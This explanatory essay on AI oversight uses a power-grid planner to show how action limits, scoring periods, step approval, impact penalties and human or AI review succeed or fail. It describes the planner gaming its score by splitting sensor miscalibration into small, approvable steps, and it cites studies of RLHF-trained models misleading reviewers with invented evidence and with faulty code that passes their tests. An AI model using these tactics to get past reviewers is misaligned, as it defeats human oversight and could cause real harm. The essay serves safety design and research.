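The approved actions still allow the planner to recreate the original failure. If a sensor reads 10 percent low, a line that should disconnect at 1,000 amps will carry about 1,111 before it does. The company approved small adjustments because sensors drift, and nobody considered what 25 downward adjustments would do. With no limit on the plan's length, the planner's best plan makes all 25, five in each district, and also replaces sensors, trims trees and postpones maintenance.

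A cap of four steps rules out that plan. It also makes each plan less useful, since replacing the sensors and trimming the trees everywhere takes ten steps and prevents 35 outages, while the best four steps prevent only 16. The company can make up the difference by asking again, but the quality of the plans declines:

| Request | Best four steps | Outages prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Replace sensors in four districts | 16 |
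| 2 | Replace sensors in the fifth district and trim trees in three | 13 |
| 3 | Trim trees in two districts and postpone maintenance in two | 10.8 |
| 4 | Postpone maintenance in three districts and lower one district's sensors by 2 percent | 9 |

The planner has not changed between requests, but it has run out of harmless steps, and its score does not favor stopping. By the tenth request, every sensor would read about 10 percent low.

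The two limits are more useful together than separately. With eight actions and five districts, there are 40 choices at each step and about 2.6 million plans of up to four steps. If one simulation takes ten seconds, 1,000 processors can simulate every plan in about seven hours. This would take more than three million years with a ten-step cap, or eight years with a four-step cap and 400 choices per step.

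By simulating every plan, the company can see what its limits still permit before the planner runs. Engineers could search the results for any plan that overloads a line in a heat wave, and they would find the sensor adjustments if the simulator tracked the true current separately from the reading. They should not simply pick the plan with the best simulated score, since that score may result from an error in the simulator.

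### A longer scoring period

A short scoring period removes the reward for gathering power slowly, but this planner has no approved action for acquiring anything. Here the one-year period mainly encourages the planner to neglect maintenance. Postponing maintenance prevents 12 outages in the first year but causes 30 in the second, so it scores −18 over a two-year period and the planner stops proposing it.

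The longer period does not stop the planner from choosing to adjust the sensors. Over two years, adjusting them all prevents 90 outages, while the risk of a blackout adds only 0.2 to the expected count. The planner therefore fills its third request with tree trimming in two districts and two downward sensor adjustments.

The second line would still earn nothing, because it takes more than two years to build. The action list and the scoring period both exclude it, so relaxing only one would still leave it out. A company that switched its limits off one at a time to measure what it lost to each would wrongly conclude that neither had kept it from building the line.

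### Approving each step

An engineer now reviews each step before a crew carries it out. The engineer would probably refuse to postpone maintenance on an old transformer even if the scoring period had allowed it. But a 2 percent adjustment looks like an ordinary correction for drift. Five such adjustments lower the reading by almost 10 percent, a change the engineer would have refused as a single step.

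Splitting a change into small steps makes each step easier to judge but the total change harder to see. The length cap helps a little, since one plan can lower a sensor's reading by at most 8 percent, but the planner can spread the adjustments over several requests. It would be better to show the engineer the total adjustment to each sensor since a crew last checked it against a reference meter.

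With step approval, the company also loses good plans that look pointless, such as an unusual order for moving load between lines. It might try to save them by showing the engineer how many outages the simulator predicts for the finished plan. If it then trained the planner on the engineer's approval, it would be rewarding predicted results again, and the sensor adjustments would score well. The company avoids this if it uses the simulator only to reject dangerous plans, because plans then don't gain approval for having few predicted outages.

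People also get tired of approving steps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but only 3 percent of its requests to take a single action. Users may have rejected some plans only because they didn't want them, so this doesn't prove that people judge plans better than single actions. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one dangerous command among their ordinary requests. They caught 13.6 percent of these commands overall, about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers may have been less careful because they weren't working on their own projects.

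An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Human testers caught only six of the 116 that it missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to just under 90 percent. If the testers' errors had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16. A designer can't multiply the miss rates of two safeguards without checking whether they miss the same things. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

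### Adding an impact penalty

The penalty in this example measures changes in how much electricity each district could safely carry at peak demand and how quickly engineers could isolate a fault. Suppose a downward adjustment changes these abilities by an average of 2 points, while replacing sensors or trimming trees changes them by 0.2. With a penalty weight of 2, the scores over two years are:

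| Step in one district | Outages prevented | Penalty | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace faulty sensors | 8 | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| Trim trees | 6 | 0.4 | 5.6 |
| Lower sensor readings by 2 percent | 3.6 | 4 | −0.4 |

The planner now finishes the tree trimming in its third request and proposes nothing more. This works because somebody chose safe peak load as one of the abilities to protect. The calculation also has to use the true current. If it used the sensor readings, lowering them would appear to create spare capacity, so a penalty that counted only losses would be zero.

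The action list makes the penalty more reliable, because the planner can't use a helper to avoid it if no approved action can build or start one. But the penalty is another obstacle to the second line, which would greatly change what the grid can do. The company prevents 35 outages a year instead of the 60 it could eventually have prevented with the line, though its staff can still propose the line themselves.

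The order of the hard limits doesn't affect which plans pass all of them, but it does affect how long the review takes. If software first rejects 900 of 1,000 proposals and an engineer needs half an hour for each of the rest, the engineer works 50 hours instead of 500. The scoring period and impact penalty must be set before the search starts, because they determine which permitted plan it returns.

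### Whether people can judge a finished plan

The last safeguard is a person who reads the whole plan. In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, an optimistic researcher suggests inspecting an oracle's plans and not carrying out the unfriendly ones. The dialogue's two objections are that people may be unable to tell which plans are unfriendly and that they may have to read many plans before they find a good one.

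Yudkowsky makes a much stronger version of the first objection in *AGI Ruin* (2022). A powerful AI searches through options that people don't consider, and its output affects a world that people only partly understand. If it finds a plan that people couldn't have found, the plan depends on something they don't know, at least that these actions lead to the result they want, so they can't work out everything the plan will do. Yudkowsky compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century, who wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold because the design relies on physical laws not yet known. He concludes that people can't check any output powerful enough to save the world from the next dangerous AI project.

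Christiano called this claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident" in his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He argued that checking a solution is much easier than producing one in almost every area of research and development. He also doubted that any single output had to save the world, since AI could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions to safety research. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guessed that his expectations differed from Christiano's mainly on how easy it is to check solutions.

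Christiano's comparison with research and development is reasonable, but engineers usually build and test a design as well as read it. Judging ideas before anyone tries them is harder. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested how well an AI system and human experts could predict which of two research ideas would work better. On ideas about language processing, the system was right 64.4 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and still beat the experts by a large margin.

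Checking that a plan is safe is also harder than checking that it works. Engineers can confirm that a grid plan works by predicting one number, but to confirm that it is safe, they have to rule out every serious side effect. They can plausibly do this for four familiar maintenance steps. Yudkowsky's argument is more convincing for plans that rely on unfamiliar science. The approved list excludes those plans, and with them anything they could have achieved.

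### What a 5 percent miss rate means

Suppose a reviewer wrongly passes 5 percent of harmful plans and correctly passes 90 percent of sound ones. If h is the share of proposals that are harmful, the share of approved plans that are harmful is

0.05h / (0.05h + 0.9(1 − h))

| Harmful proposals | Harmful plans among those approved |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 99% | 85% |

Since 0.9 is 18 times 0.05, approval divides the odds that a plan is harmful by 18. That is enough if harmful proposals are rare, but far too little if nearly all proposals are harmful, which the argument about cancer plans suggests is the case for hard goals. If 99 percent of proposals are harmful, the reviewer would read about 111 plans and approve five or six harmful ones for each sound one approved.

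The earlier limits make harmful proposals rarer, but those that remain may be harder for the reviewer to catch. Suppose that out of 100 harmful plans, 90 are obvious and 10 are subtle, and that the reviewer misses 1 percent of the obvious ones and 41 percent of the subtle ones. On average, 5 of the 100 get through. If the approved list blocks all the obvious ones, the reviewer's miss rate rises from 5 to 41 percent, and an average of 4.1 harmful plans still get through. The list blocks 90 percent of the harmful plans but reduces the number that get through by only 18 percent.

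### Why selection for approval makes reviewers worse

A 5 percent miss rate measured on ordinary plans doesn't apply to plans that a search has selected for passing review. Suppose the planner can write n versions of a harmful plan, each with an independent 5 percent chance of approval. The chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40 percent for ten versions and 92 percent for 50. A company that returns rejected plans for revision gives the planner these extra attempts. A planner that can predict the reviewer's decision doesn't need extra attempts, because it can submit the version that will pass.

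Training on reviewers' decisions makes such predictions possible. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky notes that people's mistakes are regular and predictable, so a system that learns what they approve also learns where they go wrong. Christiano partly agrees. He doubts that people could build a reward that would be safe for an arbitrarily smart AI to maximize, but he has more hope for one that becomes smarter along with the AI.

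Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in an early experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models with rewards designed to imitate human judgment, then gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long text or ten minutes to judge a program. Training made the models' answers hardly any more correct, but it raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted. On the reading questions, that share rose from 41 to 65 percent with one reward and from 47 to 70 percent with another. On the programs, it rose by 18 percentage points.

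On the programming tasks, reviewers usually wrote two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. The trained model wrote wrong programs that passed the reviewers' tests and were harder to read. On the reading questions, models defended wrong answers with invented or carefully chosen evidence. The percentages are mainly of historical interest, because these models were far weaker than those of late 2026 and the reviewers had little time, but any training that rewards approval creates the same pressure.

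### Recent measurements of human and AI reviewers

People can miss most flaws even when nobody has trained a system to hide them. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) asked 248 people to judge six step-by-step plans, three sound and three flawed, for everyday tasks such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. Among the 127 people who couldn't edit the plans, an average of about 87 percent trusted the sound ones, and about the same share trusted the flawed ones. At those rates, approval is no evidence that a plan is sound.

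The flaws were mistakes such as missing details, not hidden dangers, and one of the flawed plans still produced the right result about three-quarters of the time. Trained engineers might do much better on a grid. Letting people edit the plans didn't solve the problem, because on average their changes made all three sound plans worse and improved only one of the flawed ones.

Programmers did somewhat better in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). The 36 participants worked with a coding agent whose programs sometimes passed the automatic checks despite being faulty. They fixed 28 of 71 such faults (39 percent), although the instructions had warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. In 79 percent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the fault and 5.8 minutes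 on tasks where they missed it, so time spent was a better warning sign than confidence.

Reviewers also seemed to lose their caution quickly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The samples are small, but this pattern would be dangerous for the grid company if its scoring period and impact penalty failed, because its first two plans are harmless and the third is not. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software workers grant permissions to agents, participants also tended to supervise an agent less closely as they grew more confident in it.

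AI reviewers don't get tired, but the planner may still become too capable for them to oversee reliably. In 2025, Engels and colleagues tested several ways for a weaker model to oversee a stronger one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that, in those tests, having two models argue opposite sides worked best for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen model grew stronger. A weak reviewer can still be useful without judging the whole plan. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) found that criticism from weaker models improved a stronger model's work. For the grid, a small model might only have to flag that the same sensor keeps needing a downward adjustment.

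The company can test its reviewers by mixing known harmful plans in with the real ones. To be 95 percent confident that a reviewer misses fewer than 5 percent of them, it would need the reviewer to catch 59 in a row. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of harm that the testers thought of, and the company has to keep the result out of the planner's training. Checking the sensors is much easier and doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of the plan. After each adjustment, a crew can compare the reading with a meter that the planner can't adjust.
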